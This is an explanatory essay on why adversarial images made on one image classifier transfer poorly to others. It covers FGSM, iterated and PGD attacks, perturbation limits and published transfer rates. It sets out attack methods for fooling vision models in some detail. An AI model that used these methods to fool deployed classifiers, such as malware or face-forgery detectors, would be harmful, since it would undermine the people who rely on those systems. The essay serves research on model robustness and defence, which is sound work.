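# Why adversarial images overfit the model they are made on, and what constraints do for transfer

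## Surrogates, targets and perturbation limits

An adversarial image is a picture altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer about it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made barely visible changes to ordinary photographs, which AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, then labelled "ostrich".

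An attacker normally needs access to a model's internals to make an adversarial image, because the method calculates how the model's error would change if each pixel became a little brighter or darker. That model is called the surrogate, or source model. The target is a different model that receives the finished image and whose internals were not used to make it. If the image also fools the target, the attack has transferred. Many papers call an attack "white-box" when the attacker has access to the internals of the model under attack and "black-box" when the attacker does not. The common methods fool the surrogate almost every time but fool other models much less often.

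An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer chosen in advance. The difference matters on ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of this research, because many of its 1,000 categories are similar. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) pointed out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that an untargeted attack there can succeed by making the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. To produce more meaningful mistakes, they targeted the category the model rated least likely, which might make it mistake a dog for an aeroplane.

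### First reports, and why security researchers care

Szegedy and colleagues reported transfer in the same paper that named adversarial examples. A fairly large share of their images also fooled networks with different numbers of layers or different starting weights. More surprisingly, some fooled networks trained on a separate half of the training data. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) described an attacker who cannot see the real classifier, trains a "surrogate classifier" on similar data and attacks that instead. The paper's main application was detecting malware in PDF files.

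Because adversarial inputs can transfer between models, the owner of a deployed model cannot protect it just by preventing outsiders from inspecting it. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) showed that these inputs can transfer between quite different kinds of model, such as from logistic regression to decision trees. It also reported that classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered inputs, but only after the attackers had sent each service 800 queries and trained a surrogate to copy the answers. An attacker who trains a model independently "relies somewhat on luck", according to the overview *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), and most experiments on surrogate overfitting concern that harder case.

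### What a success rate counts

Published transfer rates use different denominators. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define the fooling rate as Q/P, where P is the number of images that fool the surrogate and Q is the number of those that also fool the target. The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divides by the total number of adversarial images, whether or not they fooled the surrogate. Suppose 500 of an attack's 1,000 images fool the surrogate, and 250 of those 500 are the only images that fool the target. The transfer rate is then 50% by the survey's definition and 25% by the benchmark's. The two rates nearly agree when an attack almost always fools its surrogate, but they differ more for weak attacks, which a study of overfitting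 has to compare with strong ones.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, average over the surrogate and seven targets, and warn that the result is not a pure measure of transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) records the target's remaining accuracy, so a lower number means better transfer.

### The optimisation problem and its size limit

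Write x for the original image, y for its correct label, f for the surrogate and δ for the perturbation, the list of changes to the pixel values. The untargeted attack is then:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the loss, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce. It is usually the cross-entropy, which for a single image is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. Raising the loss therefore lowers that probability. A targeted attack replaces y with the chosen wrong label and minimises the loss.

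Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce it. This works well for measuring how fragile one model is, but less well for comparing transfer, because the perturbation size differs from image to image.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a whole perturbation as a single number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ limit of ε lets every pixel value change by up to ε. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so under an L2 limit a large change in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere. If all N values change by exactly ε, the L∞ norm is ε and the L2 norm is ε√N (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*).

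A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel. An L2 limit of ε√N with ε = 16/255 allows every value to change by 16 on the 0–255 scale. It also allows about 590 values to change from 0 to 255 while the rest stay the same, a perturbation that the L∞ limit rules out.

The choice of norm thus favours certain kinds of attack. *Hide and Seek* (2022) measured existing attacks and found that those that spread noise over the whole picture changed nearly every pixel slightly. Attacks that paste in a local patch changed only about 6% of the pixels, but their largest single change was about fifteen times larger on average.

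Most transfer research uses the L∞ norm with ε = 16/255, or plain 16 where a paper counts brightness from 0 to 255. That is about 6% of the full range. Kurakin and colleagues tried values up to 128 and then kept to 16 or less, because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. Ten years later Wang and colleagues still describe 16/255 as common practice. But *Defense That Attacks* calls it a "high budget", and Dai and colleagues observe that gradient methods change many pixels by the full ε, which leaves visible coloured speckle. The figure is best treated as a convention that makes experiments comparable, since it does not guarantee that the perturbation will be invisible.

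### One step: FGSM

The simplest way to attack the problem is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The **gradient** ∇ₓL has one number for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss would rise as that value increased. Backpropagation computes it, as in training, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels vary.

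The method keeps only the sign of each gradient component, which follows from the L∞ limit. A small perturbation raises the loss by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at image value i and δᵢ is the change made there. The L∞ limit caps the size of each δᵢ separately at ε, so the best step changes every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, even where the gradient is small. The loss then rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. An L2 limit caps the combined size of the changes, so the best step is ε · g/‖g‖₂, which keeps the changes proportional to the gradient.

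**Step.** Multiplying by ε uses the whole allowance at once.

**Projection.** A single step of length ε cannot leave the L∞ region, but it can push a pixel value below black or above white, so in practice a final clip returns the image to the valid range.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why small changes do so much damage. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the perturbation shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while the L∞ norm stays at ε. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its contributions mostly cancel. For logistic regression, the one-step method gives exactly the worst perturbation within the limit. With ε at a quarter of the brightness range, it raised the error rate in telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, the method only approximates the worst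 perturbation, and the approximation gets poorer as the step gets larger.

### Many steps: I-FGSM

Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single long step with many short ones, recomputing the gradient after each. The iterated method, I-FGSM, starts from x₀ = x and repeats:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)))

The gradient is now computed at the current, partly altered image, so the direction can change as the surrogate's response changes. The step length α is much smaller than ε. Clip is the projection, which moves any out-of-range pixel value to the nearest value that is within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. With ε = 16, a pixel value that began at 100 can end anywhere from 84 to 116, and one that began at 250 can end anywhere from 234 to 255.

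Wang and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255 for untargeted attacks, so a pixel value reaches the limit of 16/255 only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. For targeted attacks, they allow 300 steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works the same way, except that it starts from a random point inside the permitted region.

Dong and colleagues described the two methods in terms from model training. FGSM "underfits" the surrogate because it relies on a linear approximation over too long a distance. I-FGSM can "overfit" the surrogate because it greedily follows that model's loss to peaks that other models may not share.

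### The analogy with training

Much of the later work on transfer is organised around an analogy in which making an adversarial image is like training a model, and transfer is like generalisation. Lin, Song and colleagues described the analogy in detail in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019). The pixels correspond to the trainable parameters, the surrogate to the training data, and the unseen models to the test data.

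Surrogate overfitting means raising the surrogate's loss along directions in pixel space that have little effect on other models. It is separate from whether the surrogate has overfitted its own training photographs. The analogy also suggests remedies, since whatever helps a network generalise might help an image transfer. Lin and colleagues sorted these remedies into better optimisers and "model augmentation", which treats one network's responses to transformed copies of the image as if they came from several networks.

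In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat the surrogates as N draws from a probability distribution over trained models. The attacker can raise the average loss over those N models, but wants a high expected loss over the whole distribution. They define the transferability error as how far the expected loss of the attacker's image falls below the highest achievable within the same perturbation limit, and prove that this error is at most twice the largest gap between average and expected loss. For simple multilayer networks, a complexity term in their analysis has an upper bound proportional to 1/√N.

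Most experiments on overfitting use only one surrogate model (N = 1). A network fits its weights to thousands or millions of pictures, but the usual attack fits about 150,000 pixel values to a single model, so nothing averages out that model's peculiarities. With one surrogate, the mathematics guarantees very little about transfer, though transfer may still succeed. A target with another architecture or defensive training may also come from a different distribution of models than the surrogate.

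However, models trained for the same task resemble one another. Dong and colleagues attribute transfer to similar decision boundaries around a given image. To the extent that they are right, a single surrogate is more informative about other models than a sample of one would suggest. Szegedy and colleagues took transfer as a sign that adversarial examples were more than the result of overfitting to a particular model. This is compatible with the later view that adversarial images overfit their surrogate if a perturbation contains some patterns that many models respond to and others that affect only the surrogate.

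### Three things called constraints

A limit on size is the ε of the formulas above. It fixes how far the image may move and leaves the direction open.

A limit on structure restricts the kind of pattern a perturbation can have, whatever its size. The perturbation might have to be smooth, stay within the frames of a pair of glasses, or keep working when the picture shifts by a few pixels. Attackers often impose such a requirement softly through a regulariser, which is a penalty, an average or some randomness added to the optimisation so that the result depends less on one model's details. In an early example, Biggio and colleagues limited the maximum distance and also penalised moving into regions with few legitimate samples, because a surrogate trained on little data there is a poor guide to the real classifier. They accepted that the attack would then take a less direct route on the surrogate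 and might need larger changes.

A limit on optimisation effort caps the number of steps or the computing time, and corresponds to early stopping in the analogy with training. Under the competition rules quoted in *CAAD 2018* (2018), each program had 500 seconds to process 100 images, and the organisers picked an L∞ bound on perturbation size between 4 and 16.

Experiments do not always vary the perturbation limit ε and the number of steps separately. Kurakin and colleagues tied the number of steps to ε, which gives 20 steps at ε = 16 and fewer below it. Dong and colleagues varied ε from 1 to 40 with a fixed step size of 1, so the number of steps grew with ε. Their curves for the iterated methods therefore reflect both a larger perturbation and a longer search.

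## Does a stronger attack on the surrogate transfer worse?

The usual evidence for surrogate overfitting comes from comparing FGSM, which takes one long step, with I-FGSM, which takes many short ones. I-FGSM fools the surrogate far more often, but fools other models less often. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison for their 2026 benchmark, using 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs and, as the surrogate, ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. They tested the images on three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers (which process a picture as a set of patches) and five defended systems. Both attacks had the usual limit of 16/255, and I-FGSM took ten steps.

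These are the percentages of images that each undefended model misclassified:

| Model | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 49.2 | 99.6 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2 | 33.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 |
| Swin (transformer) | 19.4 | 15.7 |
| Visformer (transformer) | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| PiT (transformer) | 14.1 | 11.7 |
| ViT (transformer) | 11.9 | 7.5 |
| Mean of the seven targets | 28.5 | 19.6 |

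FGSM fooled VGG-16 more often than it fooled the surrogate. I-FGSM fooled all seven targets less often than FGSM did. The difference was 15 to 18 points on the convolutional networks but only 2 to 4 on the transformers, which neither attack fooled often.

The means in the last row differ from the paper's "Average" column, which has 30.3% for FGSM and 27.7% for I-FGSM. That column covers all thirteen systems, including the surrogate, ResNet-50, so the I-FGSM average includes its 99.6% on that model, which is not transfer. Over the other twelve systems, including the defended ones, the means are 28.7% for FGSM and 21.7% for I-FGSM.

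Some of the defended systems had nearly the same error rate under both attacks. A network trained partly on adversarial images misclassified 40.0% of the FGSM images and 39.7% of the I-FGSM images. The benchmark counts every wrong answer, including any the network would have given on the original photograph, so much of that 40% may not be caused by either attack.

### The idea of a trade-off

Wang and colleagues attribute the I-FGSM result to overfitting on the surrogate, an interpretation nearly as old as the method. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) traces it to *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), which suggested that "there might be an inverse relationship" between how well a method transfers and how well it fools the network under attack.

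Dong and colleagues stated as fact what Kurakin and colleagues had offered as a possibility. They blamed the weakness of transfer attacks largely on a "trade-off between the attack ability and the transferability". They tested four surrogates against six targets each, and I-FGSM transferred worse than FGSM in 22 of the 24 pairs. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, for instance, taking many steps instead of one raised success on the surrogate from 72.3% to 100% but lowered success on Inception-v4 from 28.2% to 22.8%. Both exceptions had Inception-v3 as the target.

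Dong and colleagues suggested that I-FGSM gets stuck at peaks peculiar to the surrogate. The success rates fit this explanation but do not test it, because they would look the same if I-FGSM had simply changed the image less. Stronger attacks on the surrogate also did not always transfer worse in these experiments. When Dong and colleagues added momentum, which carries earlier gradients into each new step, surrogate success stayed near 100% and transfer rose above that of both older methods.

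Early results were worse for targeted attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) includes a report by the team FatFingers, which placed third in the targeted track of a 2017 contest. Using 1,000 pictures, the team made targeted images with ten iterations on single models and tested them on many others. The attacks generally worked on the model they were built for, but on other models they lowered accuracy while almost never producing the chosen label.

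### Separating the number of steps from their size

FGSM and I-FGSM differ in both step size (α) and number of steps (T). Researchers usually set T to ε/α, so a smaller step also means more steps, and comparing the two attacks cannot show which change matters. Zhang and colleagues varied α and T separately, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a limit of 16/255.

Transfer improved with more steps at a fixed step size, and with larger steps at a fixed number of steps. Given enough steps, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM, and its transfer rate then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the poor transfer of I-FGSM comes from "its small T rather than its large T", where T is the number of steps. This is the opposite of the common explanation.

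They also noticed that transfer rose with the perturbation's L2 norm, its overall length. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full ε, so its perturbation has the largest L2 norm that the L∞ limit allows. In I-FGSM, steps in opposite directions cancel. With ten steps of 1.6 on the 0–255 scale, seven up and three down leave a value 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 from where it began, when it could have moved 16. If the signs were coin flips, the typical displacement would be √10 × 1.6, or about 5, and the whole perturbation would be about a third as long as FGSM's.

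Taking more steps of the same size lets weak tendencies in the gradient's sign add up. Suppose the gradient at some pixel value is positive 60% of the time. The value then gains a fifth of a step, or 0.32, per iteration on average. It gains 3.2 after ten iterations and needs about fifty to reach the limit of 16. The usual attack stops after ten, so its images use less of the limit than FGSM's do.

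It is uncertain how much of the gap this explains. The evidence is a correlation, and anything else that changes as an attack runs would also correlate with transfer. Isolating the effect of length would require comparing the two methods at equal L2 norm. Zhang and colleagues say that length cannot be the only factor. If it were, I-FGSM could never overtake FGSM, whose perturbation is already as long as the limit permits.

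### What counts as stronger

Once an attack fools the surrogate on every image, its success rate is 100% and cannot measure any further gain in strength. Zhang and colleagues therefore recorded where the correct category ended up in the model's ranking of all 1,000 categories. Rank 1 means the attack failed, rank 2 is enough for an untargeted success, and rank 1,000 is the strongest possible result.

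They compared three losses, each with 20 steps of 4/255:

- The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss is the score of the leading wrong category minus the score of the correct one. It pushes the image towards the nearest wrong answer.
- Cross-entropy, the usual loss, spreads the push over all wrong categories in proportion to their current probabilities.
- Relative cross-entropy, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, subtracts from the usual loss its average over all K possible labels.

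The effect of that subtraction shows up in the gradients. Write P for the model's list of probabilities and Y for a list with 1 at the correct category and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the model's raw scores is P − Y. If each category in turn plays the part of the label, the average gradient is P − 1/K. Subtracting the second from the first gives

(P − Y) − (P − 1/K) = 1/K − Y

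P no longer appears, so the push doesn't depend on the probabilities the model currently gives the wrong answers. It lowers the correct score and raises all the others equally. For example, if three categories have probabilities of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07 and the first is correct, cross-entropy pushes the second category up about four times as hard as the third, while relative cross-entropy pushes both up by the same amount.

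Attacks with all three losses fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on every image, but they differed in how far they lowered the correct category's rank. Its average position was 390 with the CW loss, 753 with cross-entropy and 1,000 with relative cross-entropy. On DenseNet-121, one of the targets, the positions were 15, 34 and 72. The order was the same on all five targets, so attacks that were stronger on the surrogate were also stronger there.

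That is hard to reconcile with an inverse relationship. But the extra strength does little for an attacker who only wants a wrong answer, because most of it went into pushing down a category that no longer ranked first. Attacks using the three losses fooled DenseNet-121 on 76.5%, 75.4% and 75.8% of images, and their success rates differed by less than five points on every target.

### Targeted attacks that stopped too early

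Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argued that researchers had underrated targeted transfer because they stopped their attacks after 20 iterations or fewer. That limit came from untargeted attacks, whose transfer levels off quickly, but targeted attacks need far more iterations. Zhao and colleagues also considered the limit unrealistic, since an attacker has no reason to stop at 20. Their own attacks ran for 300 iterations, which took about three seconds per image.

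The experiments used 1,000 images, each with a prescribed wrong label. Each pixel value could change by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale, in steps of 2. Every attack in the main experiments also used three regularisers, which were momentum, gradient smoothing, and random resizing and padding of the image at each step. When images were made on ResNet-50 with cross-entropy loss, DenseNet-121 gave the prescribed label to 26.9% of them after 20 iterations, 39.4% after 100 and 42.6% after 300.

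The logit loss, which is simpler, gained much more from the extra iterations. It is the negative of the target category's raw score (its logit), so minimising it pushes that score up without limit. Its three figures were 29.3%, 63.3% and 72.5%. The two losses gave nearly equal results after 20 iterations, but were 30 points apart after 300. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) repeated the logit attack with the same settings and found 31.4%, 64.0% and 71.8%, averaged over five runs.

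Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by the size of the gradient. With respect to the target's score z, where p is the target's probability, the two gradients are:

cross-entropy: ∂L/∂z = p − 1

logit loss: ∂L/∂z = −1

As the surrogate's confidence p approaches 1, the cross-entropy gradient approaches zero. At p = 0.99, it is a hundredth of the logit gradient, so the attack has little gradient left to follow.

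This explanation seems incomplete. FGSM-family attacks keep only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so its scale doesn't matter, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their own analysis. A gradient a hundred times smaller produces the same step unless rounding turns it into zero. The gradients of the two losses also differ in direction, which may matter more. Both losses raise the target's score, but cross-entropy also lowers the scores of the target's closest rivals.

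Short runs can rank attacks in the wrong order. Zhao and colleagues also tested a third loss, Po+Trip, designed to keep the gradient from fading. Against targets that resembled the surrogates, its average success rate was higher than cross-entropy's after 20 iterations (56.8% vs. 51.6%) but lower after 100 (84.4% vs. 87.7%).

Choosing easy target labels can also make the weaker loss look better. When the target was the category that the model already ranked second, cross-entropy succeeded on 89.9% of images and the logit loss on 83.8%. When the target was the lowest-ranked category, cross-entropy succeeded on 25.1% and the logit loss on 52.8%.

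These results don't show that iterations alone are enough. In their survey, Gu and colleagues describe the finding as one about I-FGSM "integrated with simple transfer methods", an essential qualification. Zhao and colleagues also tested the three regularisers one at a time. Random resizing alone produced substantial targeted transfer, while momentum alone or smoothing alone hardly improved on the plain attack's poor results.

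### Long runs without a regulariser

*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) contains the clearest test of iteration count, although its main subject is a method that looks for flat regions of the loss surface. An appendix lists results for that method and the older attacks it builds on after 10, 100, 200, 300 and 400 iterations. The perturbation limit was 16/255, the step size was 2/255, and the targeted attacks used the logit loss. The rows for plain I-FGSM show what a long run achieves on its own.

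These are the targeted success rates, in per cent, for images made on ResNet-50:

| Attack | Target | 10 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain I-FGSM | Inception-v3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Plain I-FGSM | VGG-16 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Plain I-FGSM | DenseNet-121 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| With random resizing | Inception-v3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
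| With random resizing | VGG-16 | 7.6 | 51.0 | 56.9 | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| With random resizing | DenseNet-121 | 8.4 | 54.8 | 60.4 | 61.2 | 62.6 |

After ten iterations, both attacks have low success rates, and random resizing seems to help only a little. After 400, the attack with random resizing succeeds 62.6% of the time on DenseNet-121, compared with 4.5% for the plain attack. The plain attack gains a few percentage points by the hundredth iteration and nothing after that.

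Zhang and colleagues report a similar comparison, with cross-entropy and 200 steps of 4/255. Their plain targeted attack succeeded on 92.4% of images on ResNet-50, the surrogate, but on only 0.5% on DenseNet-121 and 0.3% on VGG-16. With the same number of steps and the three regularisers that Zhao and colleagues used, the rates rose to 100% on the surrogate, 38.2% on DenseNet-121 and 26.5% on VGG-16. The regularised attack therefore transferred better even though it was also slightly stronger on the surrogate.

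For untargeted attacks, extra iterations improve transfer even without a regulariser. Qin and colleagues tested plain I-FGSM on twelve pairs of surrogate and target, and its success rate on the target was between 8 and 17 percentage points higher after 100 iterations than after ten for every pair. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the target, for example, it rose from 68.2% to 77.4%. Between 100 and 400 iterations, the success rate changed by no more than about three points for any pair.

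Untargeted attacks probably get this benefit because their goal is easier to achieve. A perturbation that disrupts the evidence for the correct category can succeed on two models even if they output different wrong labels, whereas a targeted attack has to make both models output the same chosen wrong label.

### Overfitting without a decline

A model that overfits typically does much better on its training data than on new data, and beyond some point further training makes it worse on new data. Plain iterated attacks show the first effect, with success rates of 92.4% on the surrogate and 0.5% on another network. They show little sign of the second, since untargeted transfer rises and then levels off, and targeted transfer starts near zero and stays there.

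A few of Qin and colleagues' targeted success rates do fall slightly with more iterations. From DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the plain attack's rate falls from 6.5% after 100 iterations to 5.0% after 400, a difference of 15 images in a thousand. They report no results between 10 and 100 iterations, so they could have missed a brief peak in that range. But Zhang and colleagues, who tracked transfer as the number of steps grew, also describe a plateau.

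Attacks therefore do overfit the surrogate, but long optimisation does not seem to be the cause. A plain attack finds directions that work mainly on the surrogate from the beginning, and later steps add more of these, so early stopping, a standard remedy for overfitting in training, helps little. Cutting an untargeted attack from 100 iterations to ten reduces transfer. Stopping a plain targeted attack early saves computing time but does not improve transfer. With random resizing, stopping early loses most of the benefit.

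The trade-off between attack strength and transfer that Kurakin et al. and Dong et al. saw appears in the experiments they discussed, which compared one long step with a few short ones, but it does not hold for stronger attacks in general. Zhang et al. made attacks stronger by adding steps and by changing the loss, and neither change reduced transfer.

Researchers have only partly taken this into account. Wang and colleagues run targeted attacks for many steps but still stop untargeted ones after ten, so their I-FGSM row probably describes an attack that had not converged. They also conclude from their benchmark that optimisers that converge faster tend to transfer better. A ten-step limit would be expected to produce that result anyway, since a faster optimiser makes more progress in ten steps.

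It is unclear how much of the gap between FGSM and I-FGSM in the benchmark would close with a longer run. On VGG-16 the gap is 18 points, and Qin and colleagues gained only 9 there by going from ten iterations to 100. But their ten-step attack from ResNet-50 already fooled VGG-16 on 68.2% of images, against 36.5% in the benchmark, with the same ε and almost the same step size. Most of that difference probably comes from different trained copies of the networks or different preparation of the images. It is larger than the effect any change in the number of iterations had, so comparisons within one paper are much safer than comparisons between papers.

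Long, regularised attacks also fail on some pairs of models. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, targeted images made on VGG-16 with random resizing did not fool Inception-v3 at any of the five iteration counts. When Zhao and colleagues used all three regularisers and cross-entropy, 0.5% of the images they made on VGG-16 succeeded against DenseNet-121 after 20 iterations, and 0.1% after 300. Switching to the logit loss raised the 300-iteration rate to 13.2%, still far below the 72.5% they reached against DenseNet-121 with images made on ResNet-50.

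## What a limit on perturbation size does

A small perturbation limit ε mostly does not stop an adversarial image from overfitting its surrogate, even though it can be compared to keeping a model's weights small, a standard way to stop a model from overfitting its training data. Lowering ε weakens the attack on every model, and the targets usually recover first because the attack fooled them by a smaller margin.

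### A linear example

A made-up pair of linear models shows why. The numbers are only an illustration and describe no real network. A perturbation δ raises the surrogate's loss by w·δ and the target's loss by w′·δ, where

w = u + v and w′ = u + v′

Both models share u, while only the surrogate has v and only the target has v′. All three vectors are orthogonal, so a change along one has no effect through the others. Let |u|² = 1 and |v|² = |v′|² = 9, so that most of each model's sensitivity comes from the vector it does not share.

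Under an L2 limit of ε, the best attack on the surrogate points along w. It raises the surrogate's loss by ε|w| = ε√10, or 3.16ε. Only the shared part has any effect on the target, whose loss rises by ε(w·w′)/|w| = ε/√10, or 0.32ε. An attacker who knew u could put the whole perturbation there and gain 1ε on both models. There is also a middle course, which keeps u and shrinks the v part to a third:

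| Direction of the perturbation | Gain on the surrogate | Gain on the target |
|---|---|---|
| u + v | 3.16ε | 0.32ε |
| u + v/3 | 2.83ε | 0.71ε |
| u | 1ε | 1ε |

Changing ε scales the surrogate's gain and the target's gain by the same factor, so at half the limit the surrogate's gain is still ten times the target's. Changing the perturbation's direction alters that ratio but weakens the attack on the surrogate. In this example, shrinking v to a third lowers the surrogate's gain by about a tenth and more than doubles the target's. Removing the rest of v lowers the surrogate's remaining gain by nearly two-thirds and raises the target's by another 41%.

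The restriction also has to confine the perturbation to u, the part of w that the models share. A perturbation confined to v would gain 3ε on the surrogate and nothing on the target. The attacker can compute w but can't tell how it divides into u and v, so a structural constraint such as smoothness is a guess about which patterns the models share.

Weight penalties help in training because they shrink the weights more in some directions than in others. In linear regression, for example, a penalty shrinks the weights most in the directions where the training data vary least, which is where noise most affects the fit. A cap on the length of δ has no such selective effect in a linear model, because the best perturbation points in the same direction at every ε. The choice of norm does affect that direction, which is sign(w) rather than w under an L∞ limit, but this choice is separate from the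 value of ε.

Real classifiers complicate this in two ways. A target changes its answer only when the attack overcomes the correct category's lead, so a larger ε can raise transfer success even if the ratio of gains stays fixed. That is true of linear classifiers as well. The other complication comes from curvature. Including second-order terms, the surrogate's loss rises by about g·δ + ½δᵀHδ, where g is the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives. The best perturbation within an L2 limit is then generally

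δ = (μI − H)⁻¹g

where I is the identity matrix and μ is a number that falls as ε grows. For a tiny ε, μ is very large and δ points along the gradient, as in the linear case. As ε increases, δ leans towards directions in which the surrogate's loss curves upwards. So in a network ε does influence direction, but the formula can't tell us whether the favoured directions are shared ones.

### Transfer usually rises with ε

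Three years after *On Success and Simplicity*, its first author led a much larger evaluation, this time of untargeted attacks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, compared 23 transfer attacks with plain PGD on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. At 16/255, every attack fooled all four undefended targets more often than at 8/255. These are the success rates for plain PGD, in per cent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

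| Target | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 53.9 | 79.6 |
| VGG-19 | 50.7 | 72.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 28.0 | 43.6 |
| ViT | 12.7 | 21.2 |

PGD almost certainly fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, on nearly every image at both limits. As ε grows, the target's success rate can still rise but the surrogate's barely can, so the gap between them narrows. The gap would narrow even if the ratio of gains on the two models stayed constant, so the narrowing doesn't show that larger perturbations overfit less.

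Transfer can rise steeply as the limit increases. In *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors of AI-generated faces. Their conventional baseline attack, using images made on ResNet-50 and tested on DenseNet-121, succeeded on 5.2% of images at a limit of 4/255, 15.4% at 8/255 and 43.4% at 16/255. They also say that conventional methods fail to transfer on some images even with no limit, but they don't say how many.

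The ranking of attacks can change with ε too. Zhao and colleagues tested CDA, which trains a separate network to produce perturbations. At 8/255 it fooled DenseNet-121 on 45.4% of images, fewer than plain PGD, but at 16/255 its success rate was 99.2%, well ahead of PGD. A related method, TTP, is also weak at small ε. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because TTP draws features of a chosen category into the perturbation, and such features are hard to fit into a very small change.

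### Attacks that stop at the decision boundary

DeepFool (2016) and the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack (2017) look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label the surrogate assigns. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the current image, steps towards the closest decision boundary, and repeats until the label changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the perturbation's L2 length together with a term that favours misclassification. The parameter κ sets how far the wrong category's raw score must exceed the correct category's, and at κ = 0 any margin is enough.

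Such attacks barely cross the surrogate's boundary, so they can fail on a model whose boundary is slightly farther away. Suppose both models in the linear example change their answer when the loss rises by 1. The attack along u + v crosses the surrogate's boundary at a length of 0.32, but it would need a length of 3.16 to cross the target's. An attack along u crosses both at a length of 1, but minimizing the perturbation's size rules it out because it is about three times as long as the surrogate requires.

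Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Surrogate and target were both ResNet-18 networks and differed only in their random seeds. The rates are shares of the images that fooled the surrogate:

| Attack | Transfer (%) | L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | 3.9 | 0.18 |
| DeepFool | 5.5 | 0.41 |
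| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 30 | 82.9 | 0.99 |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 89.9 | 1.41 |

Images with minimum-size perturbations failed to transfer more than nine times in ten, even to a model very similar to the surrogate. Raising κ to 30 made the Carlini–Wagner perturbations about five and a half times as large, and most of the images then transferred. Ravikumar and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the images being low-confidence and tailored to one network. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, also recommends high-confidence adversarial examples for transfer tests.

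High confidence on the surrogate doesn't reliably predict transfer, though. When Ravikumar and colleagues switched to networks trained with a different optimiser, Adam, the κ = 30 images transferred only 25.1% of the time. The perturbations had an L2 length of 0.27, so the images apparently reached a lead of 30 on these networks after a much smaller change. PGD images, whose perturbation limit doesn't depend on the surrogate's scores, transferred 98.2% of the time between the same networks.

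Perturbations with a greater L2 length do not always transfer better. Between copies of another network, VGG-11, trained with the original optimiser, the Carlini–Wagner images made with κ = 30 had an L2 length of 1.19 and transferred 95.1% of the time, while the PGD images had a length of 1.57 and transferred 58.6% of the time. The Carlini–Wagner images did contain larger changes to single pixel values, about four times PGD's limit, so which attack made the larger perturbation depends on the norm.

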